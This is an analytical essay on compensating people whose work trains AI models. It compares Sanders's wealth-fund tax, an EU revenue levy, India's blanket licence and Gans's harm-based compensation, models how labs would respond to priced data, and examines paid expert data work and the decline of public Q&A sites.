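Sanders justifies the tax by pointing to the data used to build AI. The findings at the start of the Senate bill say that AI's economic value comes from books, songs, computer code, conversations and other work spanning generations, and that a few "oligarchs" have "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. But the tax has almost nothing to do with data. It would cover companies that run AI data centres, make chips for them or build advanced robots, including firms that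 have never trained a language model. Among model developers, it would reach those whose models took at least 10^25 calculations to train, a measure of computing power. A lab that had licensed every word it used would owe the same half as a lab that had scraped everything.

The payments also wouldn't depend on whose data was used. An American who has never been online would get as much as an American novelist, and a Nigerian novelist whose books were in the training set would get nothing. The bill makes more sense as a tax on AI wealth, morally justified by the use of everyone's data.

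There is a fairly good case for an equal payment if the marginal values of individual works add up to far less than the value of the whole, because nobody can then say which part of the whole belongs to whom. Sanders's precedent is Alaska, which has paid residents an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund for decades, whether or not they had anything to do with the oil. The size of that dividend varies, and it was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

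Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, but the general idea has wider support. President Trump has talked about giving "pieces" of AI companies to the public, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed some kind of public wealth fund. Sanders wants influence over the companies as well as a financial stake, so a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint company directors, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, among other goals.

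### A share of European revenue

*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes something much closer to a payment for data. Open Future, a European policy group, published the paper in November in response to a European Commission consultation on copyright. For publicly available content, Open Future would end the opt-out that owners have under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive. In return, companies that commercially supply access to models trained on such content would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from that access into a single EU fund.

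The charge would apply regardless of where a company had its headquarters or trained the model, so a lab couldn't avoid it by training in Japan. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, at least until somebody sold access to them. Unlike a price per item, the charge wouldn't rise when a lab used more text.

Most of the money would go through collecting societies to creators and other rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Open Future proposes setting aside another fixed share for institutions that look after public content, including libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Nobody could waive the right to payment, so a publisher could not write a waiver into an author's contract.

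The guaranteed share addresses the complaint that current licensing under Article 4 pays rights holders, who are often publishers and record labels rather than the people who made the work. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on research that makes this argument. Open Future says that licensing happens mostly between the largest labs and the largest rights holders, and that even a well-functioning market couldn't cover most of the material models learn from.

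Content behind a paywall would stay outside the scheme, and its owners could still license it. The proposal also doesn't cover chatbots' use of articles to answer questions, where publishers have been making progress. A newspaper could therefore collect the levy for its free articles, license its paywalled archive, and charge when a chatbot used today's news. If the archive licence paid much more than the levy, the newspaper would have a reason to put more of its site behind the paywall.

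Open Future leaves several parts unsettled, including the size of the shares, the treatment of open models and how to count what it calls "deemed model access". This term presumably covers cases where a company runs a model inside its own product, such as a search engine, and never sells access separately. How these cases are counted could greatly affect the size of the fund, because some of the largest AI developers also own the products that use their models.

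Mistral, a French AI lab, had called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, although it says the proposal is its own. Mistral would have to pay the levy, but it would get legal certainty about its training data, and its larger American competitors would have to pay on their European sales too.

Labs may not bear much of the cost. A study for the European Parliament (2025) concluded that users largely pay for copyright royalties through higher prices. It still found that a licence with terms set by law did better than the other realistic options under most of the assumptions tested. The study compared the options by their effect on society as a whole, so the gains to creators had to be worth the extra cost to consumers.

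### India's single licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade set up a committee in April 2025, which published a working paper on 8 December. The paper proposed giving developers a mandatory blanket licence, a single licence covering every copyrighted work they can lawfully access. The Hindu's *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) reported that publishers could not opt out. The requirement of lawful access would exclude pirate collections like the ones Anthropic downloaded.

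A new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect royalties for both members and non-members. According to The Hindu, it would charge developers only after they commercialised a model, so a university that trained a model and never sold it would owe nothing. The royalty rates could be challenged in court, according to TaxTMI's summary of the paper. Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry, had one seat on the committee and dissented.

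The Delhi High Court then took a different approach. ANI, an Indian news agency, had sued OpenAI for training on its articles and asked for an injunction while the case continued. Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. His provisional view was that the training fell within an exception in the Copyright Act and didn't infringe. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes this as the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted work infringes copyright.

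Thyagarajan reports the judge's practical reasons against an injunction in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. Bansal thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from multiple sources. Bansal also thought an injunction would hold back the models that Indian developers are building and hurt millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them without paying.

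The first of these reasons is an argument against many separate licences, and it has much less force against the committee's plan, in which a developer would get one licence and deal with one collecting body. The finding on infringement is a bigger problem for the plan. If training is already lawful, rights holders have nothing to license, and Parliament would have to start charging labs for something they can do for free. That is possible, but harder to ask for than a simpler way of paying what labs already owe. The ruling is provisional and rests on the facts of ANI's case, so it doesn't mean that Indian law can never require a licence.

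The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that it was still not ready. The paper is about whether AI-generated work can have copyright, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*. The delay doesn't directly block the licence, but it isn't encouraging for anyone waiting for legislation.

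### Paying only for proven losses

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, would let labs train on anything and make them pay afterwards for serious harm. In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) assumes that a lab can't negotiate with the owners of so many works, the same difficulty that worried the Delhi court, and asks which legal rule does best in that case.

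With full copyright, a lab that can't negotiate has to do without the work, even where using it would have harmed nobody. Without copyright, the lab uses everything, and people who expect a chatbot to take their customers have less reason to produce good new work. An earlier version of the analysis by Gans found that copyright works better than no copyright when models are small. For large models, the result depends on how much harm creators face and how much their work improves the model. Compensation after the fact can work better than either rule, because the lab gets the data and badly harmed creators recover their losses.

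In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative AI*, Gans (2024) describes a harm that doesn't require deliberate copying. For example, a chatbot may answer questions about a television series, including its plot, characters and key quotes, and some people who would have paid for the series may be satisfied with the chatbot instead.

Gans turned this into a policy proposal in "Permission to Learn", published in the *Network Law Review* on 28 October 2026. *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a critical account of it. Under Gans's proposal, creators couldn't keep their work out of training and would lose the right to statutory damages for training copies. Once a model was in use, a creator whose losses passed a threshold could recover all their lost profit, which is what they would have earned without the AI minus what they actually earned.

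Gans hasn't specified a threshold, but if it were $10,000, for example, a novelist who would have earned $40,000 but earns $25,000 could claim $15,000. One whose income drops from $40,000 to $31,000 would get nothing. If the first novelist had to spend $30,000 on experts to prove that AI caused the fall, claiming wouldn't be worth it.

This last point is Brinsa's main objection. In Gans's model, everyone can see each creator's harm after the launch, so nobody has to hire an expert or fight for a lab's records. Gans accepts that real claims are costly and that smaller creators may struggle to collect. The cost matters for incentives as well as fairness, because the scheme relies on creators expecting to be paid and labs expecting to pay. A class action could spread the expense, as one did against Anthropic, but that settlement paid the same amount for every title. Lost income varies by author,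 so it would be much harder to settle in bulk.

Brinsa also worries about timing, because a court can rule that training is fair use but only Congress can create the new right to compensation. Gans has filed a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, and on 30 October OpenAI listed it among 20 filings that back fair use. If OpenAI wins and Congress does nothing, creators will have lost their copyright claim without gaining a right to compensation.

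Gans's scheme has one advantage over the rest because it pays for lost income. An obscure biographer whose readers switch to AI-written books could therefore have a large claim. But someone who wrote thousands of helpful forum answers for free would get nothing, because they lost no income.

*When Fair Use Fails* (2025), a paper published by the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a licensing scheme that would apply only if, among other conditions, the content was demonstrably valuable for training and its producer was likely to withdraw it if not paid. Payments would therefore go to content that labs might otherwise lose. But producers would also have a reason to threaten withdrawal even if they did not intend to follow through.

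### What a levy would pay each person

Most objections to a levy are easier to judge with numbers. The table shows three ways to divide a levy on $50 billion of annual revenue. The last column uses the 482,460 books covered by the Anthropic settlement as an example of a short list of eligible works.

| Rate | Fund each year | Each of 10 million authors | Each of 1 billion web users | Each of 482,460 books |
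|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 million | $50 | $0.50 | $1,036 |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $250 | $2.50 | $5,182 |

Payments depend as much on the base as on the rate. If only a fifth of the $50 billion came from selling model access in the EU, a levy on Open Future's terms would raise a fifth of these amounts. Sanders's $1,000 a person is about 2,000 times the web user's 50 cents because his fund would draw $350 billion a year from half of an entire industry and divide it among fewer people.

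Critics often say that data payments would be tiny, and for web users they're right. Fifty cents a year won't persuade anyone to write a forum post or improve one. Some people would lose money. If a lab passed a 5% levy on in full, a $20 monthly subscription would rise to about $21.05, an extra $12.63 a year. A subscriber would get $2.50 of that back as a web user. People who don't subscribe would gain slightly at the subscribers' expense.

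The reply is to pay for useful work instead of sending money to everybody. At $100,000 a year for each job, the 1% fund could support 5,000 reporters, archivists or maintainers of free software. Open Future's fixed share for libraries and public broadcasters takes a similar approach, as does Sanders's option of spending on public services. I think this works if the aim is to keep useful material coming, but not if it is to settle a debt to each contributor.

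### Who would get the large payments

Narrowing the list makes payments bigger, as the last column of the table shows, but excludes forum users, bloggers and amateur photographers. If the 1% fund instead paid for all 15 trillion tokens in proportion to length, a 100,000-token book would earn $3.33 a year and a 100-token comment a third of a cent. A publisher with 100,000 such books would collect $333,000 a year. Under either rule, big owners would receive most of the payments large enough to notice, and simulations by Vincent and his co-authors suggest that this could happen without anyone intending it.

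Supporters can fairly answer that the existing market, in which aggregators keep most licence fees, is worse. A law can reserve part of the fund for authors and stop them from signing it away, which a lab and a publisher have no reason to do in a private contract. It could also cap what any one owner receives. These rules won't help much until somebody sets the numbers, and Open Future hasn't yet decided how large the reserved share should be. Money paid through collecting societies will also tend to reach professionals, because professionals are the ones who join. India's plan to collect for non-members addresses this in principle, but the new body would still have to find them.

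### The cost of handing out the money

A levy would be cheap to collect, because a small number of companies would owe most of it and each bill would be a percentage of a figure in the company's accounts. Distributing the money would cost more. If it cost $5 to identify each person and send the money, paying ten million authors would cost $50 million in administration, a tenth of the 1% fund. For a billion web users, the cost would be $5 billion, which is ten times the 1% fund and twice the 5% fund.

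A compulsory scheme spares labs the millions of negotiations that Meta and the Delhi court described, but somebody still has to decide who owns what. Authors and publishers claimed more than nine-tenths of the books in the Anthropic settlement, where about $3,100 a title was at stake, but they might not bother to claim $3.33.

Collecting societies could keep down the cost of making payments because they already hold their members' details. A fund could also let small sums build up over several years before paying them out. An equal payment to every resident, as in Alaska, needs no record of who wrote what, but it has the weakest connection to data. Gans's scheme would probably have the highest cost per person paid and the fewest people to pay.

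### Losing the right to refuse

A compulsory licence takes away a contributor's right to refuse, which some contributors care about more than the money. How much they would lose depends on where they live. If other US courts follow Judge Alsup, American authors will have no right to refuse, so a levy would only add a payment. The same would be true in India if Justice Bansal's provisional view holds. Europeans would lose more, because Open Future's proposal would end the opt-out for anything on the open web.

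Open Future responds that rights holders would keep control by restricting access to their work. A publisher that doesn't want its articles used for training could put them behind a paywall. This works reasonably well for a newspaper with subscribers, but not for an illustrator who needs clients to find a portfolio online and doesn't want an image generator to learn from it. The illustrator would have to choose between being visible and being left out of training, and by staying visible would receive a payment from the fund without having agreed to the use.

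Contributors who bargain together would also lose their main leverage, the threat to withhold their work, so the price would depend on legislators, regulators and judges. That could suit small contributors, who had little leverage anyway. A large publisher with a valuable archive would probably do better negotiating alone, and Open Future's rules would let it close off the archive to do so.

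## How would a lab respond if data had a price?

Labs decide how much data to use at a given price, whoever sets that price. A lab can buy less text, look for free text, have a model write some, or spend the money on computing power and research instead. Contributors' income therefore depends on how well labs can manage without their data.

### The lab's choice

Each token a lab adds to its training data is worth a little less than the last. A lab that wants to make money should keep adding tokens until the gain from one more equals the cost of buying the text and the computing power to train on it.

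By the Chinchilla formula, adding one token to a training set of D tokens lowers the model's loss by about 115/D^1.28. If lowering the loss by one point is worth V dollars to the lab, it should stop at the size where

V × 115/D^1.28 = p + c

Here p is the price of a token and c is the cost of training on it. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so training a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters, on a million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^17 calculations. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and does 10^18 useful calculations in that time, c is 84 cents per million tokens.

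If 1.4 trillion tokens was the right amount for the lab when text was free, it would want 46% less at $1 per million tokens. At $1,600 per million, the replacement cost that Kandpal and Raffel estimated, it would want only about 4 billion tokens, or 1/365 of the original amount. This last figure is very rough, because the calculation keeps the model the same size and the result lies just below the range of data the formula is based on. A lab with good substitutes for paid text would buy even less.

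### Five ways to pay

Demand falls like this only when the lab pays for each token. Suppose a lab can train on three batches of a million tokens each. Worked maths solutions would add $5,000 to its revenue, news articles $2,000 and forum posts $20. If the text is free, the lab uses all three, because each adds far more than the 84 cents of computing it requires. If text costs $1,600 per million tokens, the lab buys the maths and the news but not the forum posts. If the lab instead pays a 5% levy on revenue, it keeps $4,750, $1,900 and $19 of the added revenue, so it still uses all three.

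| Form of payment | Cost to the lab of one more token | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Price per item | Rises by the full price | Buys less, and only text worth more than it costs |
| Lump-sum licence | No extra charge after signing | Accepts or rejects the whole collection, then uses it freely |
| Share of revenue by measured contribution | No extra charge if the total share is fixed | Uses the same text |
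| Flat levy on revenue | No extra charge | Uses the same text |
| Commissioned work | Rises by the cost of someone's time | Orders only what it can't get more cheaply |

A levy takes 5% off the gain from anything the lab does to improve its model, so by the formula the lab would want about 4% less text. It would cut its spending on chips for the same reason. But the levy would give it no reason to prefer one contributor's text to another's.

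A price per item makes labs choosier about training data, which has a drawback as well as a benefit. Any number of labs can use the same forum posts, so when one lab skips them because of the price, it frees nothing for anyone else. The lab's model gets slightly worse, and the people who wrote the posts get nothing.

Paying by measured contribution could avoid that waste. If every contributor had a right to 10% of what their text earned, the lab would pay $500 for the maths, $200 for the news and $2 for the forum posts, and would still use all three. No method yet measures contribution reliably enough to do this for a large commercial model. If the lab instead paid a fixed share of revenue into a pool, the measure would affect only how contributors split the money, and the lab would behave as it would under a levy.

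When a lab pays a lump sum for a licence, it considers only how much the whole collection would add to the data it already has, as Meta did when it dropped a deal with a publisher.

### Another trillion tokens

Suppose a lab has trained on a trillion tokens of web text and wants to train on a trillion more. Buying them at $1,600 per million would cost $1.6 billion. The lab could also have a model rewrite text it already has, or train on the same text again.

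| Source of the extra trillion tokens | Cost of the text |
|---|---|
| New human text at $1,600 per million | $1.6 billion |
| Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model | $18 million |
| Rewrites by a small open model, through a paid service | $370,000 |
| Rewrites by a very small model on rented chips | about $60,000 |
| The same trillion tokens a second time | nothing |

Training a model of Chinchilla's size on the tokens would add about $840,000 in every case. The $18 million and $370,000 figures come from an early 2026 price comparison by Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models, and include the cost of processing the originals. The $60,000 figure uses the output rate reported in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which was 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours. An older project that used a much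 larger model took about 352,000 chip-hours to make 400 billion tokens, so costs depend heavily on the method.

Repeating text works well at first. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on the same text several times and worked out how much new text would have given the same result. A token in its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens.

This puts a limit on what a lab should pay for ordinary text. If one more repeated token is worth a fraction η of a new token, the highest price worth paying for the new one is

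p = c × (1/η − 1)

At a training cost of 84 cents per million tokens, the limit is about 13 cents per million when η is 0.87, and 84 cents when η is 0.5. A model with a trillion parameters costs about 14 times as much to train per token, so its limits would be about $1.80 and $12, still far below $1,600.

The most a lab would pay for new text rises as repeating its existing text becomes less useful. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models with 300. Because these are averages, the last pass is worth less than half. Their formula predicted that, with a fixed amount of text, a bigger model or more training would make results worse after five or six passes. They tested models with at most about 2 billion parameters, so the exact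 numbers may not apply to commercial models.

Labs can repeat scarce material more times when they mix it with plentiful text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that the best number of passes can be as high as 15 to 20. In the same experiments, using a larger set of slightly worse text worked better than repeating a small selection of the best text. A lab would therefore have reason to buy a specialist collection once and use it many times, but not to pay for excellent general prose if it could get decent prose for free.

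### How far rewriting can go

Synthetic text is already common in pre-training. Niklaus and colleagues cite a project that rewrote two trillion tokens, and several recent models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Models produce most of this text by rewriting web pages into forms more useful for training, such as tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, estimated how much of a training set should be text rewritten by a model, counting the computing power needed to rewrite it. For general web text, the best share rose from under 10% in their smallest training runs to 32% at 10^22 calculations. On 10 of 16 kinds of text, a 22-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture beat the model that wrote the rewrites, using about a tenth of the computing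 power. Training on a weaker model's rewrites therefore doesn't necessarily hold the new model back.

For maths and code, the best share of rewritten data rose to 100%. The rewriting model had learned from better maths and code than the web pages contained, and Roberts and colleagues suggest that its rewrites passed on some of what it had learned. Synthetic data of this kind still depends on human contributors, but they are one step further from the lab that benefits, which makes them harder to pay.

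Training only on rewritten text usually works less well than mixing in original text. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.3 across a set of benchmarks, while one trained on half tutorials and half original web text scored 14.3. The original text mainly helped with everyday common sense and made almost no difference on maths problems. Mixtures with 60% to 80% synthetic text did best.

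The same experiments suggest that labs could get by with less high-quality text. A model trained only on high-quality web text scored 11.8, and replacing half of that text with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score to 13.0. If data had a price, a lab could pay for the high-quality half and rewrite free low-quality pages for the rest.

A lab could also get several rewrites out of each purchase. Niklaus and colleagues turned web documents into four formats. If each rewrite were as long as the original, a lab would need only 250 billion tokens of source text to produce a trillion tokens of rewrites. At $1,600 per million tokens, its bill would fall from $1.6 billion to $400 million. A law that charged for each use would have to specify whether a rewrite counts as another use of the original.

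### Openly licensed text

A lab could also avoid payment by using public domain and openly licensed text. Kandpal and Raffel point to three collections of such text, the Open License Corpus, Common Corpus and the Common Pile, which each contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words. The makers of the Common Pile trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it alone, and both performed about as well as the Llama models of the same size that Meta released in 2023.

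That is good evidence that a lab could build a useful model without paying for text, but not that it could match a leading one. Open collections also differ from ordinary web text in style and subject, with many old books, government documents and academic works but less recent journalism and fiction. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that free public datasets hold down prices in private markets because buyers can use them instead.

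A lab could also start from a small set of open text and generate the rest. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a fully synthetic training set grown from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Small models trained on it answered factual questions more accurately than others of their size, with 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. But one of them declined to answer questions about 67% of the people and things outside its source articles, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. Declining is honest, but it also shows that generated text can't supply facts the source lacks. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, a 2025 release of SYNTH also scored worse than filtered web text, at 10.0 against 13.8.

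### Better choices and better methods

A price per item would also give labs more reason to discard text. One standard copy of Common Crawl holds 240 trillion tokens, and a widely used filtered version holds about 3.8 trillion. At $1,600 per million tokens, the full copy would cost $384 billion and the filtered one about $6 billion. The lower figure assumes sellers let the lab read everything before it buys.

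Filtering can discard text that would improve a model, and this loss is easy to overlook when text is free. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered sample. Some also improved when given extra documents with their words in random order. They estimate that using the full 240 trillion tokens could be best once training reaches around 10^30 calculations.

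Labs train models at far below that scale. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Even at a ten-thousandth of the computing power in the estimate, labs gain from being selective about data, and a price would give them more reason to be.

Labs can also get more out of the same text by improving their methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. But he also writes that pre-training loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A price on web text would have little effect on that stage.

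Gains that seem to come from better algorithms may partly come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and public datasets from between 2019 and 2025. Better datasets cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The data gains came from copying more of the web and selecting from it better, which was cheap because the text was free. If labs had to pay for each document they tried out, this kind of progress would cost more.

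Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for large models, which have the capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text. They also say model research has made much larger training runs possible, a benefit their comparison doesn't measure. Better methods would reduce the effect of a price on data, but nobody has measured by how much for a leading model.

### What labs buy when they have to pay

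Labs already pay for commissioned data, because nobody has posted it online for free. Mercor, which finds experts for AI companies, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose models. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

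Labs paid Mercor about $560 million in six months, nearly as much as the disclosed total for all the data deals listed by Jia and colleagues. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or roughly $400 million in that half-year.

The work is increasingly specialised. For Project Mercury, OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for stock market listings and company takeovers, according to PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. In Project Stagecraft, run through the data company Handshake AI, 3,000 to 4,000 contractors have built simulated work tasks for more than 400 job titles, including soil scientist and commercial pilot. The rates below come from that article and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

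| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Project Stagecraft | $50 to $500 |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 |
| Former bankers in Project Mercury | $150 |
| Software engineers | up to $120 |
| Filming household chores in Nigeria | $15 |

If a banker produced the equivalent of 1,000 words an hour, Project Mercury would be paying about $112,500 per million tokens, some 70 times Kandpal and Raffel's rate. A lab that won't pay $1,600 per million tokens for ordinary prose can sensibly pay this, because it has no free source of good financial models with correct answers. A model can also get more training from a task with a grading scheme than from a page of text, because it can attempt the task many times and learn from each attempt. A few hours of expert work can therefore provide enough training to use a lot of computing power.

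Pay depends more on what people could earn elsewhere than on what their data adds to a model. A man in Los Angeles earned $80 for two hours of filming himself washing dishes and wiping a stove, while a medical student in Nigeria earned $15 an hour for similar footage. The man's hourly pay was nearly three times as high, but his footage probably wasn't that much more useful for training a robot.

Pay also varies a lot between companies. On 4 December 2026, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work open to US residents, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. In law, medicine and finance, the ratio reached 12.5, with one company advertising $300 an hour and another $24. These are advertised rates in broad categories, so some of the difference comes from comparing different jobs.

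Labs are also looking for substitutes for paid expert work. Mercor has bought Deeptune, a start-up that recreates business software for AI agents to practise in. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) reports that Deeptune has copied hundreds of applications. Experts build a practice environment once, but they have to rate a model's answers every time. Mercor expects to keep 56% of its revenue after direct costs in 2030, up from about a third in 2026. Contractors' pay makes up most of those costs, so their share of revenue would have to shrink.

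They also depend on a few large buyers. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says its network has more than five million experts, so a lab that wants cheaper work has plenty of people to ask.

### Which contributors would be paid

A price per item would mostly reward people whose data a lab can't copy, repeat or generate. Experts who make new tasks would do well, as they do now. So would owners of large collections with no close equivalent, such as medical images, recordings of a rarely recorded language or a newspaper's archive.

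Ordinary writers would get very little. If a repeated token is worth half a new one, the price limit for a trillion-parameter model is $12 per million tokens. At that price, a 100,000-token book would earn $1.20. If the law set a much higher price, labs would leave most such books out, and their authors would still earn nothing. A levy could still pay these writers, because its size wouldn't depend on whether a lab chose their work.

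Ordinary writers would have more bargaining power if labs ran out of ways to get more out of old text. Labs would then need new writing, and the option of repeating old text would no longer limit what they pay for it. The money would go to people who are still writing, and someone whose forum posts from 2012 are already in every lab's collection would gain nothing from the shortage.

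## Would paid data be better data?

If labs come to need new writing, its quality will depend on why people produce it. Pay could help by keeping people in work they would otherwise give up, such as local reporting. It could also give them a reason to keep their data accurate, as long as the payments are ongoing.

A lot of good data comes from people who did the work for its own sake or to help others. Pay might weaken those motives, and it attracts people who will submit whatever earns the fee.

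### If creators get nothing

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, in a January 2026 draft of *Market Design for AI*, the paper behind the "originality penalty", treat each piece of content as an estimate of the best answer to some question. Creators decide how accurate to make their estimates, and accuracy takes effort. An AI company combines these estimates into a better one. If the company can take the content without paying, creators gain nothing from their effort, so in the model they stop creating.

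The result is this extreme because the creators in the model have no readers to sell to and no interest in the work itself, which means Wikipedia couldn't exist in the model. The prediction fits people who earn a living from their work better than it fits hobbyists.

When creators own their content and sell it separately, the combined answer reaches exactly half the accuracy that would be best for society. A dominant buyer also buys too little data. In the earlier example, the only buyer of minority-language recordings stopped at 20 hours when, on the same pattern, 40 were worth making.

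Farboodi and colleagues then extend the model over time:

knowledge now = (1 − δ) × knowledge last period + new human work + synthetic data

Here δ is the share of the AI model's knowledge that goes out of date each period. Suppose a model has 100 units of knowledge and a tenth goes out of date every year. It needs 10 units of new human work a year to stay at 100. If people supply only 5, its knowledge falls to about 67 units after ten years and eventually settles at 50.

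In this account, synthetic data doesn't help because it comes from the earlier model and adds nothing new. Farboodi and colleagues conjecture, but have not yet proved, that the market price will be high enough for creators of typical work but too low for the most original ones, who will leave for good. The assumption about synthetic data also looks too strong, since Roberts and colleagues found that a model trained partly on another model's rewrites could outperform the model that wrote them. Rewriting old pages still can't supply facts about recent events, such as a law passed last week.

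Their remedy is an intermediary that would sell creators' work together, as ASCAP does for songwriters. It would set a minimum price so that creators couldn't undercut each other. Labs would pay a low fee for each use and a high fixed fee for access, which would raise money without giving them much reason to use less text. The intermediary would then share out the money by a formula that favours unusual work:

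payment = (1 − τ) × market revenue + γ × originality × cost of the work

Here τ is a tax on every creator's revenue, and γ is a weight that the intermediary can raise when original creators are leaving. Suppose the tax is 20%. A popular writer earns $10,000 from the market, spent $5,000 on the work and has an originality score of 0.1. A more unusual writer earns $1,000, spent $2,000 and scores 0.9. The tax raises $2,200. After the formula shares out this money, the popular writer has $8,478 and the unusual one has $2,522, which now covers what that writer spent.

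Both writers would have a reason to exaggerate their costs, and somebody would have to score originality. Most creators would also lose money under the bonus and could vote to abolish it. Farboodi and colleagues are considering giving more votes to creators of distinctive work, but that would depend on the same originality scores.

### When volunteers do the work

Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, concludes that AI trained on volunteers' work probably won't cut off its own supply of that work. Gans models a site like Stack Overflow that shows each question to one contributor at a time. Answering takes effort but earns the contributor a personal reward, such as reputation. All contributors also value having the answer available, whoever writes it, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to answer.

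Suppose an answer is worth 10 points to every contributor, and its author gets another 2. The author loses 6 points by writing it, plus an extra amount between 0 and 10 that varies from person to person, and each round of waiting reduces the answer's value by 10%. People will then answer only if their extra loss is below about 1.08, although they would accept an extra loss of up to 6 if nobody else were going to answer.

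If an AI can produce every answer with an extra cost below 1, the questions that still reach the site are harder, so somebody who passes on one is less likely to see another person answer it. Waiting becomes less attractive, and people answer at extra costs of up to 1.80. Gans is optimistic because people and the AI together cover extra costs from 0 to 1.80, while people alone covered 0 to 1.08.

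The total includes the AI's answers, though. The part of the range that people answer shrinks from 1.08 points to 0.80, so they answer harder questions but fewer of them. If the AI could handle every extra cost up to 6, people would stop answering. Gans does not count this as a loss, because the AI would be answering more than people ever did. That is reasonable if the questions stay the same, but a new programming language brings questions that nobody has answered before.

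Gans also describes ways the supply could fail. A site that depends on advertising may close if too many visitors leave, and AI companies might then have to fund it. Contributors may resent giving free work to a commercial lab, which would make contributing less personally rewarding.

Paying for answers works less well once the AI exists. In the example, increasing the author's reward from 2 to 3 points raises the highest extra cost people will accept by 0.33 points without AI and by 0.27 with it. Payment also makes everyone else more likely to answer, which gives each person more reason to wait.

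### What has happened to public sites

Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions, according to counts in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026):

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 (ChatGPT appeared on 30 November) | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

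AI is not the whole explanation, because the count had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and newcomers had long complained about hostile moderation. But the count fell much faster after ChatGPT's release, and one early study estimated a 25% loss relative to other websites in the first six months. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), newer users accounted for most of the decline and experienced contributors tended to stay.

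For *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, advanced questions rose from 15% of the total to 53.8%, while basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7%. Easy questions declined mainly on subjects that the site had already covered heavily, where chatbots had the most training data.

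This fits Gans's prediction that the remaining work gets harder, but the number of hard questions fell too. If the shares hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell 89%, from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities where people seek facts or advice, such as legal and technical help, with 90 hobby communities. From the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release to the same six months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because the communities' posting trends were already diverging. Their main estimate covers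 only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people used chatbots than do now.

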